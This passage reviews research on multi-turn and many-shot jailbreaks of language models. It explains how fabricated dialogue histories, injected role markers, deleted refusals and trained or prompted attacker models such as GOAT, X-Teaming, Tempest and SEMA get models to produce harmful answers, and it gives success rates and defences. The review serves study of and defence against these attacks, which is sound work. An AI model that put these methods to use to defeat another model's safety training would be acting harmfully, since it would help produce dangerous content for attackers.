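A detector's measured performance can depend as much on the choice of harmless conversations as on the choice of attacks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector on all 537 conversations. It uses a model's gradients, the signals that normally adjust the model's parameters in training, to detect signs of an unsafe request. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly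 chosen harmless conversation, with 0.5 equal to chance. The detector scored 0.98 when the harmless conversations were short, tidy ones written by an AI model, and 0.76 when they were real ones from WildChat. The alarm threshold chosen on the artificial conversations would have flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

Sheta and colleagues also found that the detector was best at distinguishing MHJ attacks from WildChat conversations when it scored each user message separately. Adding earlier messages made it worse, which they attributed to harmless text diluting the signal. When they replaced the human attacks with 149 successful automated Crescendo conversations, scoring single messages did no better than chance. This suggests that many of the human conversations contain at least one message that looks suspicious on its own, while a successful Crescendo attack may contain none.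 A detector that does well on MHJ could therefore miss an attack that escalates gradually.

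## Many-shot jailbreaking: filling the context with invented dialogues

In Crescendo and in the human tests, attackers had to elicit every reply from the target model. An attacker who can write the assistant's earlier replies can send a fabricated history instead. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic, showed that such a history can overcome refusal training if it is long enough.

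The attack is a single long prompt. It contains up to 256 invented exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant provides it, and it ends with the attacker's real request. The researchers had a model without refusal training write the exchanges. The basic attack needs API access.

The attack became practical when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) became much larger. It was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some models accepted a million or more by April 2024, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

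### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. A model that reads a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Anil and colleagues think many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, with the model continuing the pattern in a prompt full of examples of an assistant that answers everything.

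They tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, on four kinds of harmful request. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each number of examples ("shots").

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
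| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A safety test with only eight example dialogues in the prompt would have found almost nothing. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. The judge, Claude 2.0 given some labelled examples, agreed with human labels about 98% of the time, but it mainly checked whether the model had refused or pushed back, so some of the answers it counted as successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

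A separate group within the team repeated the test, using its own code, on 200 HarmBench behaviours. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the behaviours, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best of the earlier methods that HarmBench had tried on Claude 2.0.

The evidence on other companies' models is weaker. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time once the prompt held enough examples, but the prompts asked yes-or-no questions from a test for psychopathic attitudes. Agreeing with a nasty statement is far easier to copy from examples than writing usable instructions. The Crescendo researchers also got harmful answers from GPT-4 with their own version of the attack.

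An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge may not be able to write examples that contain it, so Anil and colleagues also tried examples on other topics. For deception requests, examples drawn from all the other categories worked as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. For most other categories of request, using examples from other categories weakened the attack, though it still became more effective as the prompt grew.

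### The power law

Success rates reveal little while an attack is still failing almost every time. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, and took the negative logarithm of it. This negative log-likelihood (NLL) is zero for an answer that is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

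NLL(n) = C n⁻ᵅ + K,

where n is the number of examples and K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log NLL(n) = log C − α log n.

The intercept, log C, is the height of the line at one example, where log n is zero. The exponent α sets the slope. The larger α is, the faster the line falls and the fewer examples the attack needs. Anil and colleagues read the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples. This is only roughly right, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

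An example with invented values shows why the difference matters. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, α is 0.5, K is zero, and safety training doubles C from 8 to 16.

| Examples | NLL with C = 8 | Probability | NLL with C = 16 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1 | 36.8% |

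With one example in the prompt, the training makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely, which would look like a great success in an ordinary safety test. But the attacker can undo this by using four times as many examples. Reducing the slope would be much harder to overcome. If training had left C at 8 and halved α to 0.25, the attacker would need 4,096 examples instead of 64 to reach a probability of 36.8%. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

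For longer answers, the NLL can't be converted into a success rate this way. It sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in one exact text, so it can reach several hundred even when the model is quite likely to give some other harmful answer.

The researchers found similar curves when they gave Claude 2.0's base model examples from six ordinary question-answering benchmarks. This supports the idea that the attack relies on general in-context learning. If so, it could be difficult to remove the weakness without harming a useful ability. The evidence is indirect, though, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

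Larger models were often more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the exponent α tended to grow with model size, so larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. But on two ordinary benchmarks, the same exponent fit all sizes of an older model family well.

### Why safety training left the trend in place

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed as models went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. They then trained models on attack prompts with up to ten examples, teaching or rewarding harmless answers. When they tested prompts with about 30 examples, the intercept had risen again and the exponent had barely changed. Anthropic wrote in its summary that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

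Delaying the attack can be enough if the context window is too short to fit the extra dialogues the attacker needs. Anil and colleagues doubted that this protection would last, because adding another known jailbreak to the prompt lowered the intercept again.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. They treat the model as if it were working out what kind of text it is reading. Take a simple case with two possibilities, an assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the compliant assistant after n examples are

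odds(n) = odds(0) × rⁿ,

where r is how many times better the compliant assistant predicts each example. If refusal training lowers only the starting odds, further examples can always make up the difference. With invented starting odds of one to a million and r = 2, twenty examples bring the odds to about even. Training that makes the starting odds a thousand times worse adds only ten more.

Arora and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. The researchers don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, since the power law and other formulas fitted about as well. Their experiments on small models trained on artificial data suggest that harmful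 behaviour may return partly because a model has had too little fine-tuning. With enough of it, the small models began to lose the unwanted ability itself.

### Warnings, filters and retraining

Anil and colleagues had more success by changing the prompt before it reached the model. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on an undefended Claude 2.0. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%. Warning the model before and after the prompt that the question might be a trick reduced it to 2%. The main text gives these figures for deception requests, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The 61% is closer to the four-category average at 205 examples in the main results (59%) than to the deception figure (73%).

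The researchers did not measure whether the warning made responses worse in ordinary use, and they didn't test attacks designed to get around it. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had added some mitigations to its own systems, but did not specify which.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result from training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, where they combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation on Llama 3.1 8B. In input sanitisation, the company running the model strips the real role markers out of a user's text, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. Half of these attacks used made-up markers.

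Before fine-tuning, the model gave an appropriate answer to about 55% of the longest attacks in one set of harmful questions, and to 3–4% of attacks that tried to make it insult the user. After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 98% and 97–100%. The downward trend also disappeared on three of the four datasets and was small on the fourth.

Sanitisation alone stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful questions, but not on insults. This result may not hold for stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to interpret unfamiliar markers. When Anil and colleagues changed the markers on Claude 2.0, the attack seemed to become more effective.

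Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the made-up markers in their training data. Their attacks also differed in length from those in the original study. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on prompts with about 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65, depending on the dataset, and tested on prompts with no more than 48. They therefore showed that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but did not test whether the protection extends to longer prompts.

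For the dataset with the remaining slope, they projected that jailbreaks would return at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit in those models' context window.

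The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned just as well from harmless examples. Its style got somewhat worse. In long ordinary conversations, two model judges preferred the original model's answers more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

### Borrowed and edited histories

A fabricated history does not need hundreds of examples. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes how to insert a fabricated history through a web interface, without an API, by including role markers in the user's text. *GRAF* (2025) starts from a real conversation and removes safety warnings from the target model's replies before continuing, for the same reason that Crescendomation deletes refusals.

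In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) take the history from another model. They first jailbreak Qwen1.5-72B, an older model with weak defences, in a conversation of four exchanges. They then place the transcript in the target's history, as if the target had written the replies, and ask it to continue. Across seven target models, including GPT-4o and three Llama 3 models, this succeeded for 81.0% to 98.3% of AdvBench requests, while direct requests succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges and most of a panel of five specialists found it harmful.

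These rates may not be due to the history alone, because the attacker could try up to six transcripts per request and the final message also urged the model not to refuse. More importantly, the attacker already has a harmful answer from the weaker model before the target is involved. Hao and colleagues checked whether the target added anything. Its answers were not close copies of the transcripts, but they were only slightly more harmful, scoring at most 0.39 points higher on average on a five-point scale.

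Hao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. But consistency alone was not enough, since success on AdvBench fell to between 17.9% and 63.5% when they used transcripts from two other jailbreak methods, in which the harm was more obvious.

A warning at the start of each user message also worked well here. It told the model to refuse harmful requests, even those made through the conversation history, and cut the attack success rate on AdvBench to between 3.8% and 15.4%. Hao and colleagues argue that companies avoid such rules because they make models less useful, but their own figures suggest the loss is small. On XSTest, a set of 450 harmless and harmful prompts, the warning lowered the share that models handled correctly by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts,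 lowered that share by 13 to 18 points and still let most of the attacks through.

### Long contexts without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues found that the content of the examples often didn't matter, although it should if many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text was also effective. Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the 128,000-token limit, whereas the power law would suggest a steady rise with length.

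Most of these prompts also opened with an instruction meant to undermine refusals. When the instruction was harmless, the models largely resisted until the context was nearly full. So at shorter lengths, the filler may have been strengthening an ordinary jailbreak rather than working as a jailbreak on its own.

Without instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B behaved more as in-context learning would predict, becoming more vulnerable when shown harmful examples but not when shown harmless ones. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples than the untuned one, but more vulnerable to harmless examples. Kim and colleagues do not identify the cause, but Meta had reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the tuned model may have learned to treat a run of harmful examples as a reason to refuse.

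Harmless text may also weaken refusal by diluting the model's attention to a harmful request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B's relative attention to a harmful request fell as the harmless reasoning after it grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. This is consistent with dilution, but doesn't prove that the drop in attention causes the model to comply.

*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of input length from that of dilution by harmless text in guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless text expanded the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe inputs that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe text was repeated as the input grew, the share fell by only about 18 percentage points. If chat models behave similarly, dilution could help explain why filler works, but not why the original many-shot attack does, since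 harmful exchanges take up nearly the whole prompt in that attack.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests that they had to piece together from fragments in a long text. The models refused these requests less often than openly stated ones, especially in longer contexts. They could often assemble harmless requests hidden in the same way, so the lower refusal rate was not mainly due to failure to find the fragments. More reasoning before the answer improved refusal, but only to a limited extent.

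A longer context does not always reduce refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested models acting as agents, found that some refused much more often after a certain amount of padding. The paper suggests that something other than safety training may have triggered those refusals, so a higher refusal rate in a long context does not necessarily mean that the model has recognised the harm.

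## Attacker models that plan and run the conversation

An attacker who cannot write the assistant's replies has to get the target model to write them, and Crescendomation showed that a language model can do this in place of a human attacker. Researchers have since built attacker models that plan ahead, pursue several conversations at once, or learn from practice. They call this kind of testing automated red teaming.

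### The conversation as a search

Let g be the attacker's goal and H the history, meaning all the messages and replies so far. At each turn, the attacker draws its next message m from a policy π, which assigns a probability to every possible message:

m ~ π(· | g, H).

The target's reply r joins H together with m, and the judge's score for the reply is s = J(g, r).

The number of possible conversations multiplies with each turn. An attacker that considers five messages at each of five turns has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of messages, and the target may answer each message in many ways. The attacker can try only a few, so it needs feedback to choose well.

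The main designs use this feedback differently. A prompted agent uses the score, or its own assessment of the reply, to write the next message. A tree search uses the score to decide which conversations to continue. A trained attacker receives the score as a reward, which changes π itself. These designs can overlap. In the *SoK* survey, Li and colleagues treat refining a strategy and branching into several conversations as features that one attack can combine.

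### Prompted agents: GOAT and X-Teaming

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), which gives a general-purpose model without refusal training a goal and descriptions of seven known jailbreak techniques. Before each message, the model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its progress and a strategy. It assesses its own progress, so no separate judge runs during the conversation. Adding a technique requires only a new description, not retraining.

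The researchers tested GOAT on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which draws partly on AdvBench and HarmBench. In ten conversations per request, each with at most five turns, GOAT got at least one harmful answer for 97% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. It did better than Crescendo with the same attacker model and turn limit, but Crescendo needed more turns to reach its best performance, so the limit probably favoured GOAT.

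*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the attack among four components. A planner writes a varied set of plans for each goal, and an attacker turns a plan into messages, adapting them to the target's replies. A verifier scores each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. If the score drops from one turn to the next, a prompt optimiser revises the message using TextGrad, a method that uses a model's written criticism the way ordinary training uses a gradient. If a plan runs out before any reply scores 5, the planner extends it.

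In X-Teaming, then, H contains scores as well as text:

H = (m₁, r₁, s₁, …, mₜ, rₜ, sₜ).

The scores steer each attack while it runs but do not change any model's weights. GPT-4o was the planner and verifier in the main tests, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages.

On HarmBench, X-Teaming reached an ASR of 98.1% on DeepSeek V3, 94.3% on GPT-4o, 87.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 85% on both sizes of Llama 3. With a larger search budget, it reached 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also reached 91.8% on a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to resist multi-turn attacks, compared with only 21.4% for an earlier method, ActorAttack. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data, which came from the ActorAttack team, had mainly taught the model to resist that attack.

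These rates count a request as a success if at least one of many plans worked, with up to 50 plans per request for the Claude models. In a smaller test without the optimiser, the ASR rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty. One round of optimisation raised the ten-plan figure to 92.7%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so gaps of a few points amount to one or two requests. GPT-4o both guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded. HarmBench's classifier agreed with its verdicts 84.5% of the time, so the search may have found some answers that only GPT-4o would count as successes.

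### Tree search: Tempest

An early mistake can ruin an attack that relies on a single conversation, so *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) runs several at once. At each turn, the attacker model writes several alternative messages for every active conversation, and the target answers them all. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 10, with middle scores for partial compliance. The program keeps the conversations with the highest running totals, drops the others and repeats, a procedure known as beam search. The attacker also uses information from each conversation when writing messages for the others.

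On JailbreakBench, Tempest succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97% against GPT-4 and 92% against Llama 3.1 70B. Its success depended mostly on the number of branches. With one branch, its success rate on GPT-4 was 41%, slightly below the 46.6% that Zhou and Arel list for a single GOAT conversation.

Tempest counts the whole tree as one attempt, which makes a comparison with one GOAT conversation misleading. Ten GOAT conversations are a fairer match, and they broke 87.9% of the requests on GPT-4, about nine percentage points less than Tempest. The query counts, 48 for Tempest and 60 for GOAT, aren't directly comparable, because the 48 is an average per successful attack and the 60 is the full budget for ten conversations. A tester who stopped GOAT at its first success would often use far fewer than 60.

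If every request had a 46.6% chance of success in each GOAT conversation, at least one of ten conversations would have succeeded for 99.8% of requests. The actual figure was 12 points lower, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

### A trained attacker: SEMA

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained the attacker itself. Their attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins:

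(m₁, …, m_T) ~ π(· | g).

The formula no longer includes the history H, so this attacker cannot respond to a refusal. However, it has far fewer possibilities to search, and the target's cautious replies cannot make it drift off topic. The Crescendo experiments with reused questions had already shown that a fixed series of messages can sometimes work on a new target.

Training has two stages. Chat models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first used a short, neutral prefill to get past the attacker model's own refusals. They then fine-tuned the model on the plans it had produced this way. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of plans for each goal, a program runs them against a practice target, and GPT-4.1 mini grades the last answer in each conversation. The main reward is

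R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

with each term between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the answer addresses the original goal. Since it multiplies the other terms, a detailed answer to an unrelated question earns nothing. A separate reward encourages the attacker to format its plan correctly.

The alignment term addresses a common failure, in which the conversation drifts to a harmless subject and the target answers willingly. In a test with smaller models, removing the term cut the average ASR from 67.5% to 50.4%. When the researchers instead rewarded any answer that was not a refusal, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, so the targets stopped refusing but the attack never succeeded.

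In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was both the attacker and the practice target. With one attempt per request, SEMA's ASR on AdvBench was 79.9% on Qwen2.5 3B, 77.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% on GPT-4.1 mini. HarmBench is a better test because the researchers had used 80% of AdvBench for training. SEMA's ASR on HarmBench was 74.5%, 70.6% and 79.8% on the same three models, respectively.

All three targets are fairly small models. Another version of SEMA did much worse on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its ASR on HarmBench was 15.1% with one model judge and 39.0% with another, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the judge.

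### Sharing one reward among many turns

SEMA's reward depends on the last answer, but the training applies it to the entire plan. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each plan's reward with those of the other plans in its group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If A is positive, training makes the whole plan more likely, so it reinforces a message that contributed nothing as much as the one that made the plan succeed. Training also penalises useful messages in a failed plan as much as the one that caused the failure. Working out which steps should get the reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

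In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how often exchanges are redundant in attacks where the attacker sees the target's replies. They took finished conversations, removed one exchange at a time, kept the final message and had the target answer it again. In successful attacks, removing an exchange made the final answer safe in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of exchanges were redundant by this test. In failed attacks, removing an exchange made the attack succeed in 5.9% of cases, which suggests that those exchanges had been holding it back.

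This does not mean that an attacker could remove half the conversation. Two exchanges may have the same effect, so the attacker could remove either one but not both. The target's new answer may also differ from the old one by chance, which would put some exchanges in the wrong group.

He and colleagues built a training method called TRACE around the same test. The credit for turn t in a successful conversation is the amount by which the final score falls without it:

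cₜ = J(g, r_T) − J(g, r′_T),

where r′_T is the new final answer. Suppose the original answer scores 0.9. If it scores 0.2 without the second exchange and 0.9 without the third, the second gets a credit of 0.7 and the third gets none. TRACE converts these credits into weights that average 1, so it changes how the reward is divided among the turns but not its average strength.

Failed conversations need a different rule because there is no success to trace back to earlier messages. TRACE assigns a larger share of the penalty for failure to messages that stray from the goal, or that are much more or less harmful than messages at the same stage of successful attacks on the same target. It also penalises messages that the target refuses.

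The researchers used Qwen2.5 3B as the attacker and tested it on three open-weight models. With ordinary GRPO, the average ASR for one attempt was 72.4%. Dividing the credit in successful conversations raised it to 77.5%, dividing the blame in failed ones raised it to 81.6%, and the penalty for refusals raised it to 85.0%. Better credit assignment thus added about nine points to an already strong attacker. The paper's headline improvement of about 25% is larger because it is a relative figure, compares TRACE with another group's method, and comes from a version trained against two targets at once.

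In the same test, X-Teaming averaged a 38.4% success rate even with GPT-4o as the attacker, far below the rates in its own paper, where each request got many plans. The gap shows that readers can learn little about an attack from its success rate alone. Separate studies run controlled tests with equal budgets.

### Remembering refusals

An attacker that can edit the conversation may delete a refused message before trying again, as Crescendomation does. R³, the system in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), removes an exchange from the target's history if it fails to raise the judge's score above the previous best. The attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed.

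Researchers at the investment company Vanguard compared four versions. The figures are averages over two target models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, each paired with a test set.

| Version | Requests broken in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|
| Full R³: delete failed exchanges, keep a summary | 51.1% |
| Delete failed exchanges, pass on the judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Delete failed exchanges, remember nothing about them | 36.1% |
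| Delete nothing | 35.6% |

Deletion without memory made almost no difference, probably because an attacker with no record of its failed attempts repeats them. Adding the judge's explanation of why the last attempt failed raised the success rate by 12.2 points, which is most of the benefit. The summary added less than three points more and used slightly fewer tokens.

Novikova and colleagues also found a weakness in the judge scores that usually guide these searches. On HarmBench, conversations that scored above the bottom fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores added little. Conversations that reached the top fifth without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked in the middle. Part of this is due to R³'s own rule, because almost no new message can beat a very high score. The result still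 raises doubts about systems such as Tempest, which rank conversations by their scores. These scores may reflect whether a target has begun to cooperate without measuring how close it is to giving the forbidden answer.

All six targets in the study were older models, and one judge supplied both the scores and the final verdicts.

### PLAGUE and stronger targets

An attacker can also reuse what worked on earlier goals. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) builds an attack from interchangeable modules. A planner looks up plans that succeeded on similar goals and writes a new one. A primer uses that plan to build up the conversation, and then a finisher, which can be GOAT or Crescendo, pursues the goal directly.

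*PLAGUE* (2025), a preprint, reports in its abstract success rates of 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the more resistant models of 2025. These rates are average StrongREJECT scores, which give partial credit for partly useful answers. The preprint also reports the share of requests that succeeded on a yes-or-no verdict. The tests used 200 HarmBench requests, with two attempts at each and at most six calls to the target model per attempt.

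| Attack | o3, graded score | o3, yes or no | Opus 4.1, graded score | Opus 4.1, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 58.7% | 44.5% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| Crescendo | 37.4% | 31.3% | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| PLAGUE with GOAT as finisher | 81.4% | 66.2% | 46.5% | 31.8% |
| PLAGUE with Crescendo as finisher | – | – | 67.3% | 46.7% |

On the stricter measure, PLAGUE succeeded on about two thirds of the requests against o3 and just under half against Opus 4.1, compared with about 94% against DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. o3 and Opus 4.1 were therefore much harder to jailbreak, but an attacker with a dozen queries still often succeeded.

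No single version of PLAGUE worked best on every model. PLAGUE with GOAT did slightly worse on Opus 4.1 than Crescendo alone, and the researchers obtained their headline figure by changing the finisher. A real attacker could do the same, but in a comparison, choosing the best version after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is. When the researchers built PLAGUE up from GOAT, the largest gain on o3 came from feedback on earlier attempts, while the largest gain on Opus 4.1 came from deleting failed exchanges.

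### Whether to publish the tools

The researchers who build these systems mostly argue for publishing them. Pavlova and colleagues stress that automation can cover the known risks at scale while people look for new ones. Rahman and colleagues see training data as a major benefit, and they used X-Teaming to generate 30,000 conversations for safety training. Bhuiya and colleagues argued in the *PLAGUE* preprint that others need open access to the code and prompts to reproduce the results and develop defences.

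To defend against such attacks, He et al. used TRACE's credits to find the early messages that made later harm possible, and trained Qwen2.5 7B to handle them safely. TRACE's success rate against that model fell from 87.8% to 9.4%. R³ suggested that a service could also keep its own record of refused exchanges, so that a caller could not erase them.

The case against publication is that a tool that lets testers work faster and with less skill does the same for attackers. None of these researchers opposes publication outright, but several acknowledge the danger, and some have withheld material or restricted its use. Pavlova and colleagues released only short descriptions of GOAT's techniques, leaving out the exact definitions and example conversations to avoid helping malicious users. Rahman and colleagues require users to agree to research and defensive use. The Scale AI team restricted access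 to its human jailbreaks.

Running an attack clearly takes less computing power and expertise than it used to. TRACE's attacker has only three billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and doesn't need an expert to guide each conversation. Designing the tools may soon take little expertise too. Zhou and Arel say that an AI system called Zochi produced Tempest's hypothesis, experiments and writing, and that people checked the results and made the final edits. Feng and colleagues found that 91.1% of the AdvBench plans that worked on Llama 3.1 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini. An attacker could therefore test plans on a private copy of one model, where no company can watch, and try only the successful ones on a commercial service.

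Pavlova and colleagues reply that attackers could already get anything GOAT offers from existing jailbreaks or from open models without safety measures. This is persuasive for requests that such models can answer well, but less so for dangerous knowledge that only the strongest commercial models have. Rahman and colleagues add that determined attackers would probably discover the same weaknesses anyway, and judge that the benefits significantly outweigh the added risk, but they measure neither. The history of GOAT gives their argument some support, since PLAGUE was using the method as a component within about a year, even though GOAT's details had been held back.

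## Controlled tests of what makes multi-turn attacks succeed

A multi-turn attack's high success rate may reflect the number of attempts more than any effect of the conversation. These attacks get many attempts because they send several messages, retry after refusals and often start again with a new plan. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

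A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, and the attack stops as soon as the judge accepts one. The chance of a false success is then 18% over ten replies and 64% over fifty. (A judge that repeats the same mistakes on similar replies would produce lower figures.)

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful aims. Its results show how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. On a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, the share of scripts that worked rose from 26.6% with one attempt to 77.9% with ten, as judged by GPT-4o mini. With Meta's Llama Guard as the judge, the share for one attempt was 83.3%. Llama Guard gave the lower rate on an older test set called CoSafe, where it classified 1.9% of attacks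 on GPT-4.1 mini as successful, compared with 55.2% for GPT-4o mini.

A judge can work well on one target model and very poorly on another. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's answers agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of them and with the GPT judge on only 13.4%. Llama Guard's figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were harmful and it also flagged 60% of the harmless ones. On answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the reviewers agreed with the GPT judge 91.3% of the time and with Llama Guard 79.2% of the time.

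### Five attacks on equal terms

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published attacks in a common framework and ran them on 159 HarmBench behaviours, controlling both the budget and the judge. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the target's last reply. Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker (a later version of ActorAttack) plan their messages in advance but can revise one that fails.

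With the full budget, each attack ran as its developers designed it, with up to 50 exchanges. The small budget allowed up to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers scored the full-budget answers with each attack's own judge, then counted only the successes that three different model judges all accepted. The table gives the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025.

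| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, full budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, full budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack ranked first and Crescendo last by published success rates, which were measured under conditions that the attacks' developers chose. With both controls in place, X-Teaming ranked first, Crescendo came second and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last.

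Cutting the budget more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate but lowered Foot-in-the-Door's by less than six points. Foot-in-the-Door's rate depended far more on the judge, and on GPT-4o it fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate changed least in both tests.

On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored 67.3% under both controls, ahead of X-Teaming at 59.8% and Chain of Attack at 44.7%. It also led on the two Llama 3 models. These results show that large budgets and lenient judges do not fully explain the success of multi-turn attacks, at least on older models. The attacks succeeded much less often on GPT-5, but this may partly reflect safety classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model.

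Small differences in these tests mean little. When Crescendo's budget shrank, its success rate on GPT-4o rose by five points (eight behaviours), presumably by chance. X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 was only 11 behaviours.

A small budget also puts X-Teaming at a disadvantage, because without restarts it can't move on to another plan, which is much of its design. When Zhang and colleagues kept the three judges but restored the full budget, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four targets. Crescendo is therefore the better choice for an attacker with ten messages, while X-Teaming is better for one with fifty.

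Requiring three judges to agree biases success rates downward, because it discards real successes that any one of them misses. It may also understate what attacks with lenient judges can do. Such an attack stops once its own judge counts an answer as a success, even if a few more messages would have produced an answer that all three accepted. The sharp drop in Foot-in-the-Door's success rate therefore shows that its published rates are too high, but not how well it would do with a stricter judge guiding it.

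### Reading the replies

Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks, one at a time, to find out which part of an attack matters most. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the rules for revising failed messages or for deciding when to retry or restart had smaller effects.

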